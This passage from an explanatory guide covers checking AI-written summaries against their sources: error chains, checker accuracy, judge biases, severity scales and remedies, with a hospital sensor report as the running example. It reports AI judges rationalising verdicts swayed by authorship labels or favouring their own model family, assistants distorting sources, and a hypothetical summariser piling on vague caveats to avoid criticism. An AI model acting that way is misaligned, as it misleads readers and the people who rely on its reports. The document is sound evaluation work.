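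### Summaries of summaries

All these experiments tested a single step from source to reader, but many summaries go through several steps. One program may shorten a report, a second may combine the result with other summaries, and a third may draft a recommendation. Lee and colleagues cite two studies of such chains. *LLM as a broken telephone* (Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) found that distortions can accumulate when language models repeatedly regenerate a text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that information can degrade when people delegate document work to a model.

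Losses accumulate because each program receives only the previous program's output. If one step drops "no comparison ward", no later step can restore it without going back to the report. If a qualifier has a 90% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real chains may do better or worse, since some programs have instructions to keep qualifiers and others try to produce the shortest possible text.

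The sensor report might pass through the following steps, starting from summary A.

| Step | Text | Change from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "On two wards, falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted. There was no comparison ward, and the authors want a controlled trial before wider purchase." | Summary A |
| 2 | "Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted on two wards. The authors want a controlled trial." | Drops the comparison ward and "before wider purchase" |
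| 3 | "Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted on two wards." | Drops the trial |
| 4 | "Sensors cut falls by 29%." | Turns an association into a cause and drops the two wards |

A reviewer who compared each text only with the one before it might pass the first three. The manager can still learn from step 2 that the authors want a trial, and step 3 drops just one more claim. Yet step 3 has the same fault as summary C, because it contains none of the report's reasons for caution. If every claim in a chain of summaries follows from the text before it, the last text follows from the source, but several tolerable omissions can still add up to a serious one. Step 4 is the first to make an unsupported claim, and the text given to the program that wrote it contained no warning against doing so.

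Further processing isn't always harmful. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, merging two models' summaries produced fewer flips than a single one-pass summary (25.6% against 31.5% on filings), even though the merging program never saw the source. One summary can supply a fact that the other lacks. Editing was riskier. The researchers first let their checking program edit the summaries, but it tended to separate facts from their context and the decisions got worse, so they restricted it to choosing one summary and leaving it unchanged.

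The reviewer should compare the last text in a chain with the original source, and any reader comparison should use the same two texts. Both comparisons require someone to have kept the source. In the forecasting product, a summary that changes the decision goes through the source check, and if the disagreement remains, the system uses the original document.

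## How reliable the reviewers are

People and programs that check summaries against their sources accept some distorted summaries and reject some sound ones. Researchers usually measure a program's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human ones, so errors in the human verdicts make that accuracy uncertain.

### What people let through

Many collections of human verdicts rest on the assumption that annotators failed a summary for a single unsupported sentence, as the minimum rule requires. But the collections give only one verdict per summary, so nobody can see how the annotators reached it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues had five open language models rate every sentence of the summaries in four such collections. They took both the minimum and the mean of each summary's ratings and compared each with the human verdict.

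The human verdicts tracked the mean of a model's ratings more closely than the minimum for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. In HaluEval, the largest collection, the most accurate model's ratings correlated with the human verdicts at 0.47 when averaged and 0.39 under the minimum rule. Annotators often seem to have passed a summary because most of it was right.

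Inaccurate models could produce the same pattern, because the minimum is very sensitive to false alarms. To test this, an annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best model disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, and the worst on up to 29%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that these disagreement rates are too low to explain the pattern.

They also looked for summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per collection and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as unsupported. These percentages come from small samples. The 50% is five sentences out of ten, and the annotator confirmed 61 of 78 across all four collections. Some of the errors were stray text from web pages, which would hardly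 mislead anyone.

If human verdicts are lenient, a lenient checker will appear more accurate than a strict one. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain an unsupported sentence, and annotators reject eight and pass the other 12. A checker that correctly flags all 20 agrees with the annotators on 88 summaries. A checker that flags only the same eight agrees on all 100, so it ranks higher despite missing 12 errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained on such verdicts may learn the same leniency.

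A reviewer can guard against averaging by recording a verdict on each claim before judging the whole summary. Checking sentence by sentence is not quite enough, because Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to average within sentences too, accepting some that contained an unsupported part. The reviewer may still decide that an error is harmless, but only after recording it.

### How accurate the programs are

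Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, improved LLM judges by showing them other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the unsupported passages. They tested this method, FaithJudge, on FaithBench, the collection of deliberately difficult summaries, which has ten for each article. The judge saw nine annotated summaries and assessed the tenth. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, whereas no judge did better than 68.8% without the examples.

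When given examples, o3-mini-high flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). The average of these two rates, 84.0%, excludes summaries whose worst fault was benign or questionable. The judge flagged 34 of the 84 benign cases and 38 of the 67 questionable ones, so its verdict on a doubtful addition is weak evidence of whether a reader would object.

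FaithJudge also needs annotated summaries of the article under review. A leaderboard that reuses the same articles for every new model needs to collect these only once. A hospital with a new report has none, and checking the summary directly would take less work than annotating nine others.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer programs that need no such examples. It compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, with five decision models, which choose between fixed answers and give a probability for each without writing text. One test used 2,675 AI responses, including summaries, in which people had marked content that the source contradicted or did not support. Three of the programs had almost the same balanced accuracy.

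| Program | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

GPT-6 Sol missed few errors but flagged more than a quarter of the faithful responses. Perplexity Decider missed almost a third of the errors but raised few false alarms. Anyone choosing between them needs both error rates, because balanced accuracy hides this difference. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. The responses came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so these rates might not hold for summaries by current models, whose errors may be harder to spot.

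Small trained checkers can also compete with large models. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 tasks using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a checker misses errors or raises false alarms. FaithLens averaged 86.4 and GPT-5.2, then a leading model, averaged 86.1. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the test data because other researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. With that much doubt about the original labels, the 0.3-point lead means little. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

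None of these tests measures how well a program finds omissions. Long sources also make checking harder. Mujahid and colleagues tested checkers on science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers. For each summary sentence, a program retrieved the most similar passages from the source, and the checker scored the sentence against each one and kept the highest score. Checkers were less reliable on sentences that overlapped in meaning with many parts of the source. For example, the evidence for "The study had several weaknesses" could be scattered over a hundred pages, so no single passage would be enough to support it.

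Giving the checkers more text around each passage helped in some subjects but not in others. MiniCheck had the most stable scores, but even it had difficulty with sentences that used a negation to express the same fact, especially in legal texts. The study measured whether scores stayed the same after harmless edits, not whether they were right, and it didn't test general-purpose LLM judges. Current models may do better, but a high score on news articles doesn't show that they will.

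### What sways an LLM judge

An LLM judge should give the same verdict on the same texts, whoever wrote them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models. Each judge compared two summaries of a document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained its decision. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to an older program. Some labels were correct, some were swapped, and some were official-looking badges that meant nothing.

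When asked for an immediate verdict, the judges almost never declared a tie. When the researchers showed them false labels and then corrected the labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. Adding a meaningless badge shifted verdicts in three of the models, almost entirely towards the summary that the badge favoured. Explanations changed considerably even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalisation bias, in which the judge writes a plausible justification for a verdict influenced by something other than the texts.

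The most effective remedy was to have judges collect evidence before scoring. They wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts, and could not change the notes afterwards. They then scored both summaries from the notes alone and gave a verdict. With this procedure, judges changed only 5–22% of verdicts after a label correction and recognised 82–94% of the equal pairs as ties.

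Simply telling the judge to consider the same four criteria worked much less well. Judges with these instructions still changed 76–82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. Adding redundant words to one summary also moved 9–14% of their verdicts towards it, compared with 4–11% for judges with no criteria.

The study is limited evidence about fidelity reviews. Its judges were much smaller than the leading models, they chose between two summaries instead of checking one against its source, and the results have no margins of error. False labels alone hardly moved the immediate verdicts towards the summary they favoured, so some of the changes after the correction may have come from asking the judge a second time. Still, the precautions are easy to take. A reviewer can remove the name of the system that wrote the summary and require the judge to quote the source before giving a verdict.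 For summary B, the judge would have to quote "the sensors may reduce falls" before assessing "Sensors cut falls by 29%".

A judge can also favour its own model family without any label. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider or family. This happens because models often make the same mistakes, and a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

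Models don't favour their own summaries in every test. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge a set of systems that included the judges themselves, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini-high, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first. Using a judge from a different family than the summariser is still a sensible precaution, but the two may make some of the same mistakes.

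### When serious distortions are rare

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if few summaries are seriously distorted. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are seriously distorted and that a checker is right 84% of the time on both distorted and sound summaries. It would flag 42 of the 50 distorted summaries and 152 of the 950 sound ones.

Share of flags that are correct = 42 ÷ (42 + 152) = 22%

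Nearly four out of five flags are wrong because there are 19 sound summaries for every distorted one. In the FaithJudge test, about two-thirds of the summaries had unwanted errors, so 322 of the judge's 349 flags (92%) were correct. A hospital that saw only the 84% figure could easily expect its own flags to be as reliable as those in the test.

The checker passes 806 summaries, of which 798 (99%) are sound, but 95% of all the summaries were sound before checking. The other eight it passes are seriously distorted and will reach readers if nobody looks at them again.

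A second checker could recheck the 194 flagged summaries. If it is also right 84% of the time and its errors are independent of the first checker's, it flags about 35 of the 42 distorted summaries and 24 of the 152 sound ones. The share of correct flags rises from 22% to 59%, but requiring both checkers to agree also raises the number of missed distortions from eight to about 15. Counting a summary as flagged when either checker flags it would miss only one or two distortions, but would produce about 280 false alarms.

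The second checker is useful to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Error correlation measures how much two checkers tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always fail together. The table shows the effect of this correlation when a summary needs a flag from both checkers.

| Checkers | Distorted summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
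|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42 | 152 | 22% |
| Two, error correlation 0 | 35 | 24 | 59% |
| Two, error correlation 0.56 | 39 | 96 | 29% |
| Two, error correlation 1 | 42 | 152 | 22% |

The value of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges.

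Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

With an error correlation of 0.56, these three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, or 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56). Models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with each other. The correlation between the errors of leading models and smaller open ones was much lower, at 0.07, so a smaller model may provide a more independent second opinion, though it is also wrong more often. A mixed panel of 11 models was right by majority vote on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

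Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither is closer to checking a summary than choosing the better response is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave 1,000 items of this kind to nine models from seven families and found that the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

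Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Even so, the panel scored 72.0% on these items and its best member 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost nothing. Tamber and colleagues found something similar on FaithBench, where a majority vote of four judges scored 80.2% and o3-mini-high alone scored 84.0%.

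Combining different kinds of program has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues took the cases on which one decision model was least confident and passed them to another, which raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of the five types of error they studied. That gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best settings on the same items they used to measure it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and LLM judges tended to make mistakes in the same places when scoring work against set criteria, so passing cases from one to the other helped little.

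### Dividing the work between people and programs

People spend the least time reviewing when a program checks every summary and they read only those it flags. The time saved depends mainly on the number of false alarms. The next table applies the error rates from Liu and colleagues to the same 1,000 summaries, assuming that a person needs ten minutes for each one and makes no mistakes.

| What people read | Summaries read | Hours | Distorted summaries found, out of 50 |
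|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 167 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Sol's flags | 321 | 53 | 47 |
| Jev's flags | 177 | 29 | 40 |
| Perplexity Decider's flags | 65 | 11 | 34 |

At the prices in the test, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $4 for all 1,000 summaries and Perplexity Decider about three cents. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of 42 extra hours of reading. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 13 additional distortions could do. It probably is for summaries of drug doses, but probably not for summaries of staff newsletters.

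Human reviewers make mistakes, and a program's output can influence them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two collections of news summaries that people had already labelled. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree. They could see the label, each model's explanation and any passage it had flagged. When the models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the researchers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other.

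In 78 cases, people had originally passed the summary but at least one model flagged it, and the researchers upheld 72 of these flags. In another 40 cases, people had originally rejected the summary but both models passed it, and the researchers accepted 27 of these passes.

The models may well have been right, since Zhang and colleagues also found that annotators had missed real errors. But the researchers may have deferred to a confident explanation. They didn't accept every model's judgment. In 19 cases, GPT-5 Mini alone passed a summary that both Gemini and the original label had marked as unfaithful, and the researchers agreed with GPT-5 Mini only once. In those cases, though, Gemini's explanation pointed to a specific error. Nobody reviewed the same summaries without seeing the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped the researchers judge correctly or unduly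 influenced them.

A hospital could reduce this influence by having the reviewer record her own verdict before she sees the program's. Her batch would need to include some unflagged summaries, or she would know that the program had flagged all of them. The hospital could also include a few summaries with known errors that the program had passed and a few sound ones that it had flagged. The share of these on which she repeated the program's mistake would show how much she relied on it.

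People also need to check some of the summaries that a program passes. In the earlier illustration, eight of the 806 passed summaries were seriously distorted. A random sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. That chance is too low to protect individual readers, but regular samples would show whether the program was missing more serious distortions than expected.

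Another approach is to have people review only the cases where the program is unsure. This works if the program's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that decision models were overconfident and that their probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, so some errors would come with high confidence and never reach a person.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. A hospital could use past summaries that two people have checked claim by claim. The set should include serious omissions, since the published tests leave them out. The hospital should measure misses and false alarms separately.

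People and programs can also split a review. A person who knows what decision the reader faces first lists what the summary must contain. A program then looks for each item and checks the summary's claims against the source, and the person rereads the doubtful passages. With a source as short as the sensor report, the person hardly needs the program.

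## Grading the findings and reaching a verdict

After the comparison, the reviewer has a list of differences and must decide whether the summary can go to its reader. This requires grading each difference by its effect. Counting them won't help much, because summary A leaves out almost as many claims as summary C.

### Four questions about each difference

1. Does the source support it?
2. Would it change what the intended reader believes or does?
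3. How much harm could result?
4. Could the reader notice the problem before acting on it?

When a summary adds or alters a claim, the reviewer looks for a passage in the source that supports the summary's wording. When a summary omits something, she checks whether the source supports the conclusion readers would draw from what remains. She should name the statement that the omission makes misleading, as a court does with a half-truth. Summary C shows that support from the source isn't enough to determine the grade.

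How a discrepancy affects beliefs and decisions depends on the summary's recorded reader and purpose. If reviewers can't agree on the effect, they can give the source to one group of readers and the summary to another, ask both the same questions, and compare the answers.

Harm depends on what the reader could lose, how many people her decision affects and whether she could reverse it. The manager could cancel a sensor contract after a year, but a doctor can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed.

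Some errors are easier to notice than others. If the manager read "Sensors cost £48 a ward a year", she would probably ask for the correct price, because hospital equipment is rarely that cheap. "Sensors cost £84,000 a ward a year" looks reasonable, so she would put it in her budget. Omissions tend to be harder to notice than either, because they leave no odd wording in the summary.

### A scale of severity

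The answers lead to one of four levels, shown here with invented examples for the hospital manager.

| Level | Effect on the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | She would believe and do the same after reading the source | The summary leaves out the dates of the study |
| Minor | She gets a wrong idea that wouldn't affect her decision | "The sensors arrived in February" |
| Major | She could make a different decision, at a cost she could recover from | "Sensors cut falls by 29%" |
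| Critical | She could make a different decision that causes grave or permanent harm | "Wards with sensors no longer need night checks" |

A neutral difference isn't a distortion, and the other three levels are distortions of increasing severity. The reviewer can lower a grade by one level if the reader would almost certainly notice the problem and check it before acting.

Translation reviewers use a similar scale. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for assessing translations, the reviewer marks each error and records its type and severity. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a guide from the translation software company Localazy, gives 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for minor, 5 for major, and 25 or an automatic fail for critical. Neutral findings still belong in the record, and Smartling's *What is MQM* recommends that level for suggestions based on preference.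 Reviewers also need to know what the levels mean. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, a study with novice raters, gave them a written explanation of the error types and severity levels.

MQM treats additions and omissions as accuracy errors, because a translation should convey everything in its source and nothing else. A reviewer might well mark a major error if a French translation of the sensor report left out the nine false alarms, but the same omission from summary A is neutral.

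MQM's points are also less useful for summaries. Localazy describes subtracting the total from 100 or dividing it by the number of words. Transius, a group at the University of Geneva, has its own scheme, which averages penalties over every 1,000 words of the source and matches the result to an overall level of quality. If a summary of a 50,000-word report contained one critical error, which Localazy weights at 25 points, it would lose only 0.5 points per 1,000 words of source. A plain total would avoid this problem, but it would count 25 wrong dates as much as one wrong drug dose.

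The worst finding should decide the verdict on a summary. A summary passes if every difference is neutral or minor. If any difference is major or critical, somebody has to correct the summary before the reader sees it. If the main claim is wrong, or most of the text needs changing, the reviewer should reject the summary and ask for a new one. Before passing a summary with several minor distortions, the reviewer should consider them together, because three small overstatements of the same result could sway a decision even if none of them would alone.

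### Journalists grading answers about the news

In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists graded AI output by its likely effect on readers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" The questions came from real searches, and most of the broadcasters translated them into their own language.

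The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who rated the 2,709 answers. For each criterion, the journalists chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. On accuracy, "some issues" meant errors that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could.

| Criterion | What the journalists asked | Answers with significant issues |
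|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy | Are the facts and direct quotations right? | 20% |
| Context | Can a non-expert understand the answer? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Is it clear which is which? | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Does the answer add opinions and attribute them to the broadcaster? | 6% of answers that used or mentioned its content |
| Any of these | | 45% |

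Another 36% of the answers had only lesser issues, so a reviewer who counted every fault would have failed 81% of all the answers. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 30% to 37%. Part of that gap arose because 42% of Gemini's answers linked to no specific page. A missing link makes a claim harder to check but doesn't distort the source.

The assistants were answering questions, not summarising one supplied document. They chose their own sources, and the journalists judged accuracy by the facts on the day of the answer. Copilot, for example, wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. If the article described such a trial, a reviewer checking the answer against it would object only to the missing date. The 45% therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI summaries distort their sources.

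Some of the errors distorted a source in the sense used here. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The figures 25 and 219 both come from the source, but leaving out the 29 made a strong finding look weak, and readers could not have noticed this from ChatGPT's answer alone.

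Copilot named Francis as the current pope but gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis, but their mistake was harder to notice because they didn't give the date.

An error can also harm the people a text describes. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article said the new investigation began during his appeal. The BBC journalist called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". The wrong order of events might matter little to a casual reader, but it could make the police look slow to act. A reviewer should therefore include harm to third parties when grading severity.

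The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters' evaluations. The assistants may have done worse in some languages, but the journalists probably also applied different standards, even though the organisers had given everyone definitions and examples. Project teams rechecked ratings of significant issues, which was better suited to removing false alarms than to finding missed errors. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they had an interest in the result.

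Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in this one, though this is a limited comparison. In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented a replication with results close to those from other countries (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. At a United Nations event in July 2026, the EBU's side was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures come from assistants running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer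 models have since overtaken.

### Doctors grading clinical notes

The medical study that Williams cites is closer to a fidelity review, because each AI-written note had a single source, a consultation transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript in both directions, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The study's "major" category, for errors that could affect diagnosis or treatment, covers both the major and critical levels used here.

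| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The invention rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. Asgari and colleagues conclude that invented content is more likely to cause harm than omitted content. That is true of any one error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions, so a review that looked only for inventions would have missed most of the serious errors. The gap may be smaller when counted in facts rather than sentences, because people repeat themselves in conversation and one missing fact can account for several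 transcript sentences.

Fabrications made up 43% of the inventions, and negations, in which the note denied a relevant fact, made up 30%. Asgari and colleagues found the negations most worrying. These often appeared in the treatment plan and contradicted the consultation, and a colleague reading the note later could struggle to tell which version was true.

For each major error, the researchers then combined its likelihood with the harm it could do. Their harm levels depend on the severity of the injury and the number of patients affected, so an error that could kill several patients ranks above one that could kill a single patient. By the same reasoning, an error in a summary for every ward manager in a hospital group deserves a higher grade than the same error in a note to one of them.

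All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes. The AI-written notes came from one model, GPT-4, and most of the consultations were mock. The doctors received £5 per note for checking about 29 sentences against a transcript of about 110, so some may have hurried. The totals also combine 18 experiments, most with different instructions and one with clinician-written notes, so they aren't the error rates of any single system.

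Even so, few studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity grades, readers cannot tell how much of that content would matter to a patient.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedy should change as little as possible while removing the distortion.

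| Finding | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral difference | Accept it | Summary A has no dates |
| Missing qualifier | Restore it | "On two wards" goes back into summary B |
| Useful material from outside the source | Label it, after a separate factual check | "Background, not from the report" |
| Misleading order or grouping | Reorder the claims | The rise in staffing moves next to the drop in falls |
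| Wrong main claim, or several serious findings | Return the summary for rewriting | Summary B |
| More detail than a short text can hold | Send the reader to the source | "Before buying, read sentences 3 to 6 of the report" |

A reviewer who returns a summary for rewriting should say what the new version must keep. Asgari and colleagues first told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. A later prompt dropped that warning and asked the model to preserve quantities, include all important negative findings and write "unknown" where the transcript gave no information. Across 25 consultations, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. The researchers changed several parts of the prompt at once, so they can't say which change helped.

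Rewriting can also make a text worse. When the researchers had GPT-4 extract separate facts from the transcript before writing the note, it made 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. The reviewer should therefore check the whole rewritten summary, not only the sentences she complained about.

Sending readers to the source is a weak remedy on its own. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports on a 2026 survey in which 4% of respondents always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom seldom use chatbots for news, so the rate among regular users could be higher. The summary should still include any serious warning itself and use the link only as a supplement.

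### A record that others can check

Someone who disputes a verdict should be able to repeat the review. The record therefore needs:

- the exact text of the source and the summary, with the date of each
- the system and the prompt that produced the summary
- the reader, the purpose and the list of claims that had to survive
- the matching passages, class, severity and reason for each difference
- the name of whoever made each judgement, and the prompt given to any LLM judge
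- the remedies, the final text and the verdict

The EBU and BBC study saved every answer with its links and date. The dates mattered because a news story could change between the answer and the review. Web pages change too, so a link to the source can't replace a saved copy. The study also asked journalists to describe each significant issue in their own words. Asgari and colleagues likewise required a written reason for each classification.

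An entry for summary C might read: "The summary leaves out sentence 3, 'There was no comparison ward.' The manager would think the sensors caused the drop from 31 to 22 and could buy them. The omission is major because a year's contract costs £48,000 a ward and she won't see the report. The fix is to add the sentence."

The supplier of the summary can't rebut the entry by replying that every word of the summary is true, because the entry doesn't claim otherwise. If the supplier thinks managers wouldn't draw that conclusion, a comparison of readers can test this. If the supplier disputes the severity, the hospital's finance department can say what a wasted contract would cost. When somebody changes a grade, the original grade should stay in the record beside the reason for the change.

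### The costs of passing and rejecting

A reviewer can pass a distorted summary or reject a sound one, and both mistakes do harm. A correction is worth making when the following is true:

Chance that the error misleads the reader × loss if it does > cost of the correction

In the invented reader test, summary C raised the share of managers who would buy sensors by roughly 32 percentage points. Suppose a manager is considering sensors for two more wards, at £96,000 a year, and half of the extra purchases would be wasted. The expected loss is 0.32 × 0.5 × £96,000, or about £15,400. Adding the caveat "There was no comparison ward" would take five words. Adding the dates of the study would change no decisions, so it isn't worth even a few seconds of her time.

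When a reviewer rejects a sound summary, the reader has to wait or decide without the information. The replacement may be no better, even if a person writes it. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinical notes written by people contained an average of one error and four omissions. Reviewing can also be slow, and journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. A hospital might accept that delay for a purchase or a treatment guideline, but not for an email about parking.

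Reviewers who punish every omission also encourage longer, more cautious summaries. A system trying to avoid criticism might write: "The sensors may possibly have had some effect on falls, although various other factors might also have contributed, and further research could perhaps be useful." The manager learns neither the size of the drop nor the recommendation to run a trial before wider purchase. "Could perhaps be useful" also weakens that recommendation, so the excessive caution has altered a claim. If every summary came with the same vague warnings, she might learn to skip them and miss an important one.

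Very short texts can leave out necessary context. Copilot had significant issues with context in 23% of its answers, compared with 10% to 13% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot's answers were the shortest. A summary is the right length when it includes every claim on the list of those that must survive, and little else.

### The verdict on the three summaries

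The table grades the differences for the hospital manager, assuming that none of the wards she has in mind is a dementia ward.

| Summary | Difference | Class | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No dates, staffing rise, false alarms or cost | Omission | Neutral | Accept |
| A | No mention that the authors say sensors may reduce falls | Omission | Neutral | Accept |
| A | No dementia finding | Omission | Neutral | Accept |
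| B | "29%", calculated from the two counts | Addition | Neutral | Accept |
| B | No counts, so she can't see how few falls there were | Omission | Minor | Give 31 and 22 |
| B | "Cut" in place of the authors' "may reduce" | Altered claim | Major | Restore "may" and the authors |
| B | "In hospital patients", with no mention of two wards | Omission | Major | Restore "on two wards" |
| B | No mention that there was no comparison ward | Omission | Major | Add it |
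| B | No recommended trial | Omission | Major | Add it |
| B | No dates, staffing rise, false alarms or dementia finding | Omission | Neutral | Accept |
| C | No mention that there was no comparison ward | Omission | Major | Add it |
| C | No recommended trial | Omission | Major | Add it |
| C | Cost directly after the drop in falls, which invites her to work out a price per fall prevented | Structural change | Minor | Put the warnings between them |
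| C | No dates, staffing rise, false alarms, dementia finding or "may reduce" | Omission | Neutral | Accept |

The missing staffing rise is neutral in B and C only if the comparison ward goes back in.

Summary A passes. Summary B fails and goes back for rewriting because everything except the price needs to change. Summary C needs a correction before the manager sees it: "Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted on two wards, but there was no comparison ward. The authors want a controlled trial before wider purchase. Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year." This lengthens the summary from 20 words to 35, which is about half the length of the report.

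For the manager of a dementia ward, one of these grades changes.

| Question about A's missing dementia finding | Hospital manager | Dementia-ward manager |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support what she would conclude? | Yes, the result is promising but needs a trial | No, she would expect fewer falls among her patients |
| Would it change her decision? | No | Yes, she might volunteer her ward or set aside money for sensors |
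| How much harm could result? | None | Wasted money and staff time |
| Could she notice? | Nothing to notice | No, summary A doesn't mention groups of patients |
| Severity | Neutral | Major |
| Verdict on summary A | Pass | Correct before use |

Adding the dementia finding corrects summary A for her, and the rest can stay as it is. If she were planning to replace some night checks with sensors, the omission would be critical, because her patients could fall as often as before with fewer staff watching them.
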